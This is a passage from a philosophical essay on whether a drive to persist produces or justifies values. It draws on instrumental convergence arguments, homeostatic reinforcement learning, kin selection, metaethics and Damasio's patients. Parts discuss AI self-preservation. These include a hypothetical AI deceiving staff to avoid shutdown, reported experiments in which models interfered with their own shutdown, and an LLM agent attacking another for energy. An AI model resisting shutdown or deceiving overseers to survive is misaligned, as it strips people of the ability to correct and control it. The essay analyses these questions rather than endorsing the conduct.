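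This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim to predict self-preservation while knowing nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow himself mentions that a system trained for a task may well want to do that task, but he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. He concludes that we need to investigate what desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss his results and say that the exact force of such arguments is still under investigation.

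### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mainly asks whether AI systems would seize enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, and he wants to keep earning it. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

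The same can be true of survival. A man with failing kidneys may badly want to live and still refuse to buy a kidney from somebody desperate enough to sell one. Suppose the cataloguer also valued honesty towards the staff, 0.8 as much as the catalogue, and could avoid being switched off only by deceiving them. It would gain 0.7 and lose 0.8 by deceiving them, so it would let them switch it off.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues, who proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, an agent does better to keep its options open under most possible goals. In a simplified case, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and it assigns each state a different value. If we rearrange those values among the states in every possible way, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the arrangements,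 and the agent would do better to avoid it in the rest.

Thorstad tests this reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move about inside forever, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there, so engineers could keep an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. If that sounds implausible, it is presumably because a sensible agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, we can infer little from the number of states about where the agent will go.

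In Thorstad's other example, an old lady is crossing the road, and he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made some assignments far more likely than others. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of a superintelligent machine.

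That depends on how reliably training gives machines good values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because of how language models talk. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give good reasons and fail to act on them, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes experiments in which some models interfered with their own shutdown.

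Gallow and Thorstad can both accept that having a goal often gives an agent some reason to survive. Gallow thinks it plausible that some of the means on Bostrom's list would be useful, and Thorstad finds it unsurprising that agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. They object to predictions about what agents will do and how far they will go. An agent that wants to survive for the sake of a goal must already have that goal.

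### A drive first and reasons later

A newborn baby turns towards a touch on the cheek and sucks, which helps it stay alive, long before it has any idea of a future to live for. Some years later, the same child wants to be there when the family's dog has puppies. Both explanations can therefore be true of one life, because the baby's drive keeps it alive long enough to care about things, and what it cares about then gives it new reasons to live.

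This is not circular, because the early drive and the later wish are different things, and a person can have one without the other. A man who has lost all interest in life may still jump out of the way of a bus. A woman with severe depression may have no appetite but make herself eat because her children need her. In most people the two work together, but they explain different actions. Someone jumping clear of a bus has no time to think about his family, but he may well think of them when he takes his blood pressure tablets every morning.

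Survival can also begin as a means and become an end. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it will buy, and that some come to want it for its own sake. Someone who takes up healthy living to see her grandchildren grow up might likewise become attached to staying alive for its own sake. Her values would then have produced a wish to survive that no longer depended on them.

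So we can't tell from a being's self-protection whether a drive to persist produced its values. The cataloguer might guard its power supply as carefully as a bacterium swims towards food, but its designers gave it its concern for beetles, and it protects itself only because of that concern. To find out whether an agent was like this, we could finish its task for it, or offer it a better successor, and see whether it still resisted being switched off. If it understood the offer and resisted anyway, it would presumably want something besides the finished task, possibly its own survival. The test would rarely work on people, because hardly anyone in good health has finished everything he cares about, and the closest example, Elina Makropulos, is a fictional character.

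## Which values a drive to persist would produce, and whether they deserve to be kept

A newborn baby's drive to suck keeps it alive before it cares about anything. What the baby later comes to want depends on how such drives work, because no animal can judge each action by waiting to see whether it survives. If a bird tested berries by eating them, a deadly one would kill it before it could use what it had learned.

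### Evolved stand-ins for survival

The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term *vicarious selectors* for mechanisms that do some of natural selection's work in advance. An example is the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. According to a memorial issue of the journal *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), Darwin believed that animals could acquire useful habits during their lives but didn't explain how that ability evolved, and Campbell's idea filled this gap. Campbell proposed that organisms learn by rules that evolved by natural selection. Natural selection made some experiences pleasant and others painful, so an animal that repeats what felt good and avoids what hurt will usually do what helps it survive and reproduce.

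Stand-ins can have stand-ins of their own. Heylighen, building on Campbell's work, gives the example of pain, which makes an animal pull back from a thorn. An animal that can imagine the pain will walk round the thorn bush. Heylighen describes a hierarchy of such mechanisms, in which the later ones tend to be more abstract and to deal with events further in the future. He thinks our sense of beauty and fairness also has roots in very old instincts. No mechanism combines all these reactions into a single score for survival, so hunger can drive an animal toward food while fear holds it back.

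Campbell's idea needs an account of what makes one thing a stand-in for another. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Vicarious Selectors* counts even a crystal as a selector, because it holds molecules in arrangements that would have been stable anyway, and so speeds up their selection. *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell did not explain the relation, and proposes that a stand-in must regulate an organism's behaviour and internal state. That would include the bitter taste but exclude the crystal, which has no behaviour to regulate.

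Even a good stand-in sometimes fails. Heylighen mentions sweet fruit that is poisonous, and adds that natural selection weeds out animals that regularly make such mistakes. But selection takes generations, and it works only if the mistakes leave the animals with fewer descendants. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, and people who know this still enjoy it.

Babies seek sweetness for its own sake from the start, not for the calories in milk, although their liking for it has helped them to survive. This differs from the case Mill described, in which people first wanted money for what it would buy and later came to want it for itself. Sweetness does not begin as a means for the baby, but seeking it can stop serving survival.

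If a pill could supply all the nourishment a person needs, many people would take it on a busy day, but most would feel a loss if they could never eat a meal again. By Kubala's test, that feeling shows that they value meals for their own sake. A drive to persist that works through stand-ins for survival, such as eating, can therefore give an animal many final ends without making survival one of them.

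### How a need could become a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical account of how bodily needs could produce rewards. They start from homeostasis, the keeping of internal conditions, such as temperature or energy, within the limits a body needs. Each condition has a *set point*, or ideal level. The animal's *drive* is its distance from the set point, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

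r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here *H* is the present state of the body, *K* is the change that the outcome makes to it, and *D* is the drive.

When there is only one need, the simplest measure of the drive is the difference between the set point and the present level. If an animal's set point is 10 and its energy level is 4, its drive is 6. Eating 3 units of food raises its level to 7 and lowers its drive to 3, so the reward is 3, the amount by which the drive fell. At a level of 10, the animal has no drive. The same meal would then raise its level to 13 and its drive to 3, so the reward would be −3.

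On this simple measure the meal also earns 3 at a level of 7, although food is more rewarding to an animal the hungrier it is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula:

D = (Σ |h* − h|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>, added up over all the animal's needs

where *h** is the set point for a need, *h* is its present level, and *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the meal earns about 9.5 at a level of 4 and 5.2 at a level of 7. When *n* is greater than *m* and both are greater than 1, the formula also implies that one strong need makes it less rewarding to satisfy another. This fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

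Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward will also keep its body as close as it can to its set points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Under the simple measure used earlier, an animal could get from 4 to 10 by eating two meals, for a reward of 3 + 3 = 6. It could also starve itself down to 1, losing 3, and then eat three meals, gaining 9, which also totals 6. An animal that weighted all rewards equally would therefore have no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way. If each step counts for only 0.9 as much as the step before, the direct route yields 5.7 and the detour about 4.3.

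An agent that learns from this reward can stay alive without any idea of death. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. It never strayed more than 40 units away in a million trials. Each step in the wrong direction was slightly punishing, so the agent usually turned back before going far.

The proof assumes that the animal correctly estimates, on average, what food and drink will do for its body. The animal makes this estimate from taste and smell, long before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it. Animals that got the same amount of water directly into the stomach did not, although water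 quenches thirst equally well by either route. The sensation of drinking was apparently what rewarded the animals.

Both groups eventually stopped pecking at the useless green key. Learned stand-ins may therefore differ from built-in ones. A learned signal for water loses its attraction when the water stops coming, while saccharine seems to keep its attraction for people who get no calories from it. Keramati and Gutkin can explain how money acquires value by predicting food, but they have more difficulty explaining a miser who goes on loving money he will never spend.

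Keramati and Gutkin account for overeating by adding a bonus, *T*, to the reward for very tasty food. Suppose *T* is 6 in the version with *n* = 3 and *m* = 2. At the set point, another meal lowers the reward by 5.2 but adds a bonus of 6, so the animal eats it and reaches 13. One more would lower the reward by 9.5, which is more than the bonus, so it stops there. The bonus describes overeating without fully explaining it, since they add it to reproduce the behaviour. But it shows how an animal could have a reward system that mostly serves its body and still pursue pleasure even when this harms its body.

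### Whether care for others follows

Nothing in these equations refers to another animal. An agent that wants only to return to its own set points has a reason to help others when it will get something back. Spinoza thought that people who reason well would find that they nearly always get something back from helping others.

Spinoza says in a note to Proposition 18 of Part IV of the *Ethics* that nothing is more useful to human beings than one another, because two people with the same nature who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone. Proposition 37 adds that a reasonable person will want for others the same good he wants for himself. People are most useful to each other when they live by reason, so each has grounds for wanting the others to live that way. A reasonable person also wants understanding most of all, and one person's understanding leaves no less for anybody else.

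This is a good argument for cooperating with people who can help us and for sharing things that don't run out. It is much weaker when two sailors have one lifejacket, or when a stranger is dying and will never be useful to anyone again. Spinoza accepted that the argument has limits. In another note to Proposition 37, he grants that animals have feelings but says we may use them as we please because their nature differs from ours.

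He also considered someone who could escape immediate death by breaking his word. He argued that if it were rational for this man to deceive, it would be rational for everyone, and people could then never join forces in good faith. This explains why it would be bad if everybody broke their word to save themselves, but not why this man should die to protect the general practice of keeping promises, which his single lie will hardly weaken. If he ought to keep his word anyway, the reason can't be that doing so preserves him.

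### The survival of an individual and of its genes

A parent who runs into a burning house to save her children isn't doing it because they will be useful to her later. Evolution can explain her behaviour, but only if we distinguish her survival from her genes' survival.

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out roughly when a gene for helping relatives will spread:

r × b > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring her relatives have because of her help, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a relative has inherited the same copy of a gene. Suppose a squirrel sees a hawk. If she keeps quiet, she will live and have two more young. If she calls out, the hawk will kill her, but three of her sisters will escape and have two young each. Full sisters have a relatedness of ½, so *r* × *b* is ½ × 6, or 3, which is more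 than *c*, which is 2. A gene that makes squirrels call in such situations can therefore spread. If the others were cousins, with a relatedness of ⅛, *r* × *b* would be only 0.75, and selection would favour keeping quiet.

The squirrel's own drive to persist would keep her quiet in both cases. Her calling must therefore come from a separate tendency, which evolution also produced and which can overrule that drive. She isn't trying to spread her genes either, since she knows nothing about them. Her reaction to a hawk near her sisters stands in for the success of her genes, much as sweetness stands in for nourishment.

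If we say that the mother in the burning house has a drive to persist in her children, "persist" no longer refers to her own existence. The claim that survival produced her values is then a claim about the survival of her lineage.

Even the broader claim doesn't cover the prisoner on hunger strike if the prisoners she is helping are not her relatives. They might return the favour or admire her, but neither would do her much good if she died. Spinoza held that people refuse food only when outside causes compel them, never from the necessity of their own nature. The prison gave her a reason to protest, but other prisoners in the same conditions kept eating, and presumably she differed from them in how much she cared.

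A more plausible explanation is that our ancestors lived mostly among relatives and among companions who would return their help. Evolution could then have given them a general concern for the people around them, which now extends to strangers. If so, this concern evolved because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and hers no longer does that. Her concern is a mistake by the standard of genetic success, but she has no reason to adopt that standard.

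Customs and institutions shape such concerns too, and not always for the better. Campbell (1975) blamed the short-sighted selfishness of nations on social evolution, not on human biology.

### Agents that try to survive

Computer experiments can study a survival drive apart from the history that produced ours. Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, gave three agents the aim of surviving in a text adventure game and measured how ethically they behaved. The language model GPT-4o wrote each scene and its four choices. A separate copy of GPT-4o decided which choices were fatal and scored the choices from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love, with self-preservation at 50.

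Two of the agents were neural networks that estimated the chance of surviving each choice. One improved through simulated evolution, which varied the network and kept the versions that predicted survival best. The other improved through a statistical method that adjusts a single network. The third agent was GPT-4o itself, with summaries of earlier scenes to learn from. The agents, which earned no reward for ethical behaviour, played 500 easy scenes, 500 medium and 500 hard, then 300 test scenes that mixed all levels of danger.

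Waldner and Miikkulainen report that as danger rose, the evolved network became more ethical and the other network became less ethical. The ethical scores of the third agent, GPT-4o, rose very slightly (r = 0.117, p = 0.049), with danger accounting for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o's average scores had fallen steeply with danger (r = −0.883). Because this result changed direction between versions, it is weak evidence of how a survival drive affects an agent's ethics.

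The scenes also changed. In the later version, choices that let the player live had an average ethical score of 51.5 at medium danger, against 41.7 for fatal ones, and at high danger the two averages were almost equal. In the earlier version, where scores ran from 0 to 1, fatal choices were more ethical on average at high danger, scoring 0.79 against 0.63 for safe ones. If an agent only wants to survive, whether it has a reason to be decent or a reason not to be depends on how safe decency is in its world. This fits the limits of Spinoza's argument, though the experiment can't show whether decency is more often safe or dangerous.

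None of the agents had much at stake, either. The networks learned to predict which choices a language model would label as fatal, and GPT-4o had already learned from a great deal of human writing about how people ought to behave. GPT-4o's behaviour also depends on how the prompt describes the situation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), it attacked another agent for energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game.

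### Agents that share each other's needs

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested more directly whether self-maintenance leads to helping. Its first simulation was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour who had none. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step unless the agent gets food. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes the food to the Partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

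As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an action is rewarding if it reduces the Possessor's drive. This drive is about 0.05 when the Possessor's energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In some versions, Yoshida and Man also added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own. The table gives the Possessor's expected drive after one step if it is well fed and the Partner is hungry.

| What counts towards the Possessor's drive | If it eats | If it passes the food |
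|---|---|---|
| Only its own energy | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own energy and half the Partner's drive | 1.55 | 0.37 |

A Possessor that responds only to its own energy does better by eating, because it has a one-in-ten chance of going hungry if it passes the food. When the Partner's hunger counts partly as the Possessor's own, the Possessor does much better by sharing.

The researchers trained agents 20 times under each of four conditions. Possessors that responded only to their own energy rarely passed the food, and their runs stayed short. Letting them observe the Partner's energy made almost no difference. Possessors that shared the Partner's drive but couldn't observe its energy passed food often, and their runs became long, though they often fed the Partner unnecessarily. Those that could both observe the Partner's energy and share its drive gave food more selectively, when the Partner needed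 it.

In a second simulation, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of squares to reach the Partner. It also had to infer the Partner's condition from a simulated facial expression, by learning how its own expressions matched its own energy. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor could only infer the Partner's condition, about 2,150 when it shared the Partner's drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it did both.

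But these agents didn't exactly have a drive to persist. A Possessor that let its Partner starve also ended its own run, but the reward measured only changes in its drive, so it received no direct penalty for ending the run. A Possessor that wanted the run to continue, and understood what would end it, would have had a selfish reason to share.

A third simulation is closer to the situation Spinoza had in mind. Both agents could move about and find food, but either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so both stood to gain from helping each other. Yet they learned to help only when they shared each other's drives. Spinoza could answer that he was writing about people who reason, while these agents learned by trial and error and could not make agreements. But many animals are in the same position as the agents, and the result suggests that being useful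 to one another may not be enough to make them help.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) concluded from an earlier version of these experiments that helping requires some motivation beyond the agent's own homeostasis. The researchers supplied that motivation in their simulations, but kin selection might have supplied it in animals.

An agent can share another's distress without caring about them. Suppose a father could take a pill that stopped his daughter's pain from upsetting him. If he wanted only to reduce his own distress, the pill would suit him as well as a cure for her. Most fathers would want the cure, and many would think it wrong to take the pill. A linked Possessor would not prefer the cure, because anything that removed the Partner's contribution to its drive would be equally rewarding.

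### Whether serving survival makes a value worth holding

A drive to persist might explain why we like sweet food, and perhaps why we keep agreements with people we need. The justificatory claim is that such values are worth holding because they serve survival. G. E. Moore argued against claims of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "helps us to survive", it would be pointless to ask whether something that helps us to survive is good, just as it is pointless to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But we can sensibly ask whether it was good that a man survived a shipwreck by pushing a child off the raft, so "good" doesn't mean "helps us to survive".

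Moore's argument is about meaning, and many philosophers think it proves less than he supposed. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Being good might likewise be the same thing as serving survival, even though the words differ in meaning. But chemists had evidence that water was H₂O, while the evidence here suggests that goodness and serving survival are different things. The man on the raft served his own survival by doing something terrible, and the hunger striker did something admirable that put her survival at risk.

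A defender might say that the survival of the group is what matters. This standard gives a better result in both cases, but a worse one if a group would be safer without its weakest members. Most of us would then judge survival by some other value, such as fairness.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution might seem to give us reason to distrust our values. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street makes such an argument against realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value, and asks realists how that influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

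If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to what is really good, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The other possibility is that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise what was really good, but Street thinks there is a better scientific explanation. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children did so, and more of those children survived. This would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct.

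David Enoch, a realist, replies that the coincidence needn't be so extraordinary. If survival is at least somewhat good, then by pushing our judgements towards whatever promotes survival and reproduction, evolution has also pushed many of them towards the truth, without anybody having to detect the truth directly. This reply gives survival a modest part in justifying our values. It requires survival to be one good thing among others, but doesn't make other things good because they promote survival.

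Street's supporters object that Enoch assumes an evaluative truth when our ability to know such truths is what is in doubt. Enoch can answer that we also have to rely on our eyes to investigate whether they are reliable. But we can explain how accurate sight helped our ancestors survive, for example by keeping them from falling off cliffs, without assuming that survival is good.

Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On her view, the evolutionary origin of parental love neither justifies it nor shows that it is mistaken, since there is no independent truth about value for it to get wrong. Parents have reason to keep it if it holds up when they examine it in light of everything else they value.

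### What creatures care about and what they can't help doing

In her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures*, Christine Korsgaard says she thinks that nothing is good unless it is good for some creature. Oil is good for an engine only in the sense that it helps the engine work. But animals, she argues, perceive the world as attractive or threatening, and those perceptions guide them towards what keeps them alive. Food is therefore good from the animal's own point of view, as well as useful to its body.

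She also argues that we are committed to taking this good seriously. When we pursue food, comfort or freedom from pain, we treat our own good as something that matters, and these things matter to us because we are animals. It would be arbitrary to say that they matter for us but not for a dog.

On this account, things matter because they matter to some creature, not because they help it survive. A dog in the last week of a painful illness, for example, may have nothing to gain by living longer. The account also leaves conflicts between creatures unresolved. A fox needs to eat the rabbit and the rabbit needs to get away, and we can know what is good for each without knowing whose good should come first or whether we should interfere.

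Someone might still argue that survival is a standard we cannot reject, because living things can't help striving for it. This would resemble another of Korsgaard's arguments, that certain principles bind everyone who acts because following them is part of acting. Enoch criticises arguments of this form in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", who does almost everything that agents do but lacks whatever aim supposedly makes someone an agent. If told that he isn't an agent, the shmagent can ask why he should care. Similarly, trying to checkmate your opponent may be part of playing chess, but that gives you no reason to try unless you have some reason to play.

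The philosopher Luca Ferrero replies that agency isn't like chess, because nobody can opt out of it. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because a person who couldn't stop playing chess might still have no reason to win. Similarly, even if a reluctant smoker could never quit, that wouldn't make his next cigarette worth having.

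Survival is harder to defend than agency here, because people can and do reject it as their highest aim. A hunger striker feels hungry and refuses to eat. Ferrero's reply doesn't work against her, because she can ask whether her survival is worth what she would have to give up for it and answer that it isn't.

People can evaluate their evolved values without first settling whether survival is good. Suppose a woman feels disgust at a neighbour's scarred face and learns that disgust probably evolved to protect people from infection. She knows that scars aren't infectious, and she thinks people deserve fair treatment, so she has good reason to disregard the feeling. She may also learn that she loves her daughter because parents who loved their children left more descendants. But she has learned nothing new about her daughter, and none of her other values gives her a reason to love the girl less.

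## What else holding values requires: feeling, caring, memory and other people

The woman who learned how parental love evolved went on loving her daughter. Her love involves more than a settled preference for this child over others. She is frightened when the girl is ill, and she would be alarmed to notice her love fading. She remembers what she promised her daughter last week, and if she began to neglect the girl, her sister would probably tell her so. Philosophers and psychologists have argued that feeling, caring, memory and other people are each necessary for having values. But an agent might need some of them only to keep its values or to act on them.

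### Elliot and the card decks

Much of the evidence about feeling comes from a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was a successful businessman until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons had to remove part of his frontal lobes along with the tumour. Afterwards he still scored well on intelligence tests, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. He lost his job, lost his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner, and went through two divorces. He described all this calmly, and told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

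In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes a similar pattern in other patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They remember facts, speak and solve logical problems normally, but they struggle to plan a working day, and they choose companions and activities that lead them to lose money and standing. They also show little emotion in situations that most people find emotional, and Damasio suspected that this explained their bad decisions.

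Damasio argues that the brain learns to link kinds of situation with the bodily states that accompanied them, such as the sinking stomach of someone who has just lost money. When a similar choice comes up, the brain recreates that state, either in the body itself or in its own map of the body. He calls the recreated state a *somatic marker*, from the Greek word for body. It marks an option as good or bad, so the person can quickly reject or favour it. He writes that without markers, options become "virtually equalized", and the patient has to compare them all by logic, which is slow and often goes wrong.

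A card game showed that Elliot was not indifferent to everything, though he sounds like the indifferent reasoner, for whom every outcome was worth 5. He had passed the standard laboratory tests, so in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) devised what became known as the Iowa gambling task to measure what was wrong with him. Their papers call him E.V.R. Each player received $2,000 in play money and took cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. The players didn't know in advance that the game would end after 100 cards. Every card paid something, and some also carried a penalty. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that half the cards in decks A and C cause losses, compared with one in ten in decks B and D.

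| Deck | Pay per card | Loss-making cards in every ten | Total penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players took cards from the high-paying decks, A and B, at first and then moved to C and D. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain did just as well, although several of them had poor memories. Elliot and six patients with similar damage tried C and D but kept going back to A and B. Healthy players improved when they played again, but Elliot never did, even though he replayed the game a month later, the day after that, and six months later.

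Greed or indifference to losses might explain this. To test both ideas, Bechara and colleagues reversed the schedule in another version of the game, so that penalties came at once and rewards came later. In results they had not yet published, the immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the later rewards did. In the original game, the patients also avoided a deck after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner. So they reacted to immediate gains and losses but seemed unable to let more distant consequences guide them.

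*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) tested for the missing markers by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. After playing for a while, healthy players began to sweat before picking a card. None of the seven patients did. A year later, Bechara and his colleagues reported that healthy players begin to sweat before risky choices, and to avoid them, while they still can't say which decks are bad.

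Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this claim in 2004. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* recounts, they thought the original questions about what players knew and felt about the game were too vague to reveal what players had learned. Their own questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate what the deck would pay and cost. Players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) questioned players after every ten cards while recording their skin conductance. They found that better choices followed knowledge of the decks, not a difference in skin conductance between good and bad decks.

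These results weaken the idea that bodily feelings steer healthy people before they know what they are doing. They don't explain the patients' choices, since some patients apparently realise what will happen and choose badly anyway. Maia and McClelland suggested a simpler explanation, that the patients have trouble unlearning an early preference. The bad decks look best at first because their heavy penalties come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks caused heavy losses from the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

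So the card game is poor evidence that Elliot lost his values along with his feelings. His life is better evidence, but it is hard to interpret. He answered questions about ethical dilemmas much as healthy people do. Perhaps he still valued his marriage and his savings but could not act on those values. Or perhaps he only knew what he used to value. On Kubala's view, valuing something requires being emotionally open to it, so if nothing about his marriage could move Elliot, he no longer valued it. Damasio's hypothesis doesn't settle which interpretation is right. It doesn't even require feeling in the ordinary sense, since he thinks that markers can influence decisions unconsciously.

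### Chalmers's Vulcan

Elliot's case shows at most what human beings need. The philosopher David Chalmers asks whether any possible being could have values without feelings. In *Reality+* (2022), he imagines a more extreme version of the Vulcans from *Star Trek*, who pride themselves on being unemotional. His Vulcan is conscious, so it sees colours, hears music and follows arguments, but its experiences have no *valence*, meaning that nothing ever feels good or bad to it. It may still want to advance science or help those around it, and Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work.

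Chalmers is arguing about whose lives matter morally, and he assumes that the Vulcan could value its goals, which is not obvious. A Vulcan geologist might spend forty years mapping a mountain range and then lose her maps in a fire. She feels no dismay, but she starts again the next morning, turns down easier work, and has no use for equally good maps of another range. When she notices that chess puzzles are taking up her evenings, she judges them a waste of time and stops doing them. The mapping guides what she does, and she judges her other wants by it. She lacks only the sense of loss that Kubala tests for.

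An opponent could say that the geologist is just a more complicated thermostat, since a thermostat also keeps returning to its setting. Hume would add that she needs some passion to go back up the mountain, though what he called a calm passion might be enough. The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that what matters morally is consciousness that presents its subject with reasons for action, even if it is neither pleasant nor painful. That could distinguish the geologist from the thermostat, which has no experiences, because she might be conscious of the mountains as worth mapping.

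The disagreement is then about whether anything could seem worth doing to a being that never felt good or bad. Imagining the geologist can't settle it, because someone who thinks this is impossible will say we have only imagined a woman who hides her feelings.

Real people offer only partial cases. The woman with severe depression who makes herself eat for her children's sake isn't a Vulcan, because she feels misery, but she may value her children at that moment without getting any pleasure from them. She might never have come to love them if she had never enjoyed their company. People probably need pleasure and pain to acquire most of their values, and Elliot's troubles suggest that they need some emotional response to act on those values reliably. But neither point shows that valuing something consists in having such feelings.

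### Machines with vulnerable bodies

If feelings do matter, engineers might try to build a machine that has them. Kingson Man and Damasio proposed a way to do this in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). Like Weinbaum and Veitas, they complained that the usual definition of intelligence takes goals for granted, and they wanted a machine with its own goal of staying in working order.

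Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials that are full of sensors and that a sharp edge could cut, and having them keep their internal conditions within safe limits. A robot with a hard metal casing is in little danger from its surroundings and needs few signals about its own condition. Their robot would have to connect what it saw and heard with what was happening to its body, learning, for example, that broken glass means damage and a charging point means recovery. Man and Damasio expected such a robot to cope better with unfamiliar places and to have something equivalent to feelings. Heylighen holds the related view that a being cannot feel or suffer without a vulnerable body.

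A robot like this would have rewards that depend on its own needs, like Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals. It is much less clear whether a cut would hurt it. Engineers could fit an ordinary car with scratch sensors and program it to avoid hedges, but few people would think the car suffered when scratched. Man and Damasio don't claim to have solved this problem, and offer their machines partly as a way to investigate it.

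Even if the robot felt something, its feelings would concern its own condition. Man and Damasio recognised that such feelings would not make it considerate, and suggested linking them to the feelings of others. When Man and Yoshida later tested such a link in simulations, the agents rarely shared food without it. A vulnerable body might therefore give a machine feelings but leave it valuing very little besides itself.

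### What caring adds to a preference

Someone can have a stable preference without caring whether it lasts. If a man who has ordered vanilla ice cream for thirty years woke up tomorrow preferring chocolate, he would order chocolate and think no more about it. His neighbour speaks Welsh with her few remaining relatives. If she noticed that speaking it was becoming a chore, she would worry, and she might join a Welsh choir to revive her interest. She cares about Welsh in a way that he doesn't care about vanilla.

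The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about this difference for much of his career. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A drug addict may hate his craving and want to be moved by his wish to quit instead. Frankfurt says that this addict *identifies* with the wish to quit, and that the craving feels like an alien force when it wins. Another addict may have the same two desires and not care which one wins. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*. The reluctant smoker is not a wanton, because he takes sides against his craving.

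Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If the addict can be at odds with his craving, he could also be at odds with his wish to be rid of it, and a third layer of desire would only postpone the problem. Frankfurt's later account of caring relies less on layers. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he wrote that a person who cares about something makes himself vulnerable to loss when it suffers and open to benefit when it flourishes. He also argued that nobody can care about something for only a moment, as they can desire it, because caring means guiding one's conduct by it over time. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he added that people who care about something will try to revive their desire for it if the desire fades, as the Welsh speaker does.

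Caring of this kind seems to be part of having a value, and it also helps to keep the value in place. But Häggström's paperclip machine might meet most of Frankfurt's conditions. Its plans go well or badly as paperclip production rises or falls, and it would take steps to restore its desire for paperclips if that desire weakened. So either the machine cares about paperclips or Frankfurt's account leaves something out.

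John Haugeland, another philosopher, would have denied that the machine cares. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing language, and he thought a reader needs a life of her own to understand a story about, say, a man who betrays a friend, because she has to know what it is to have friends and to be ashamed.

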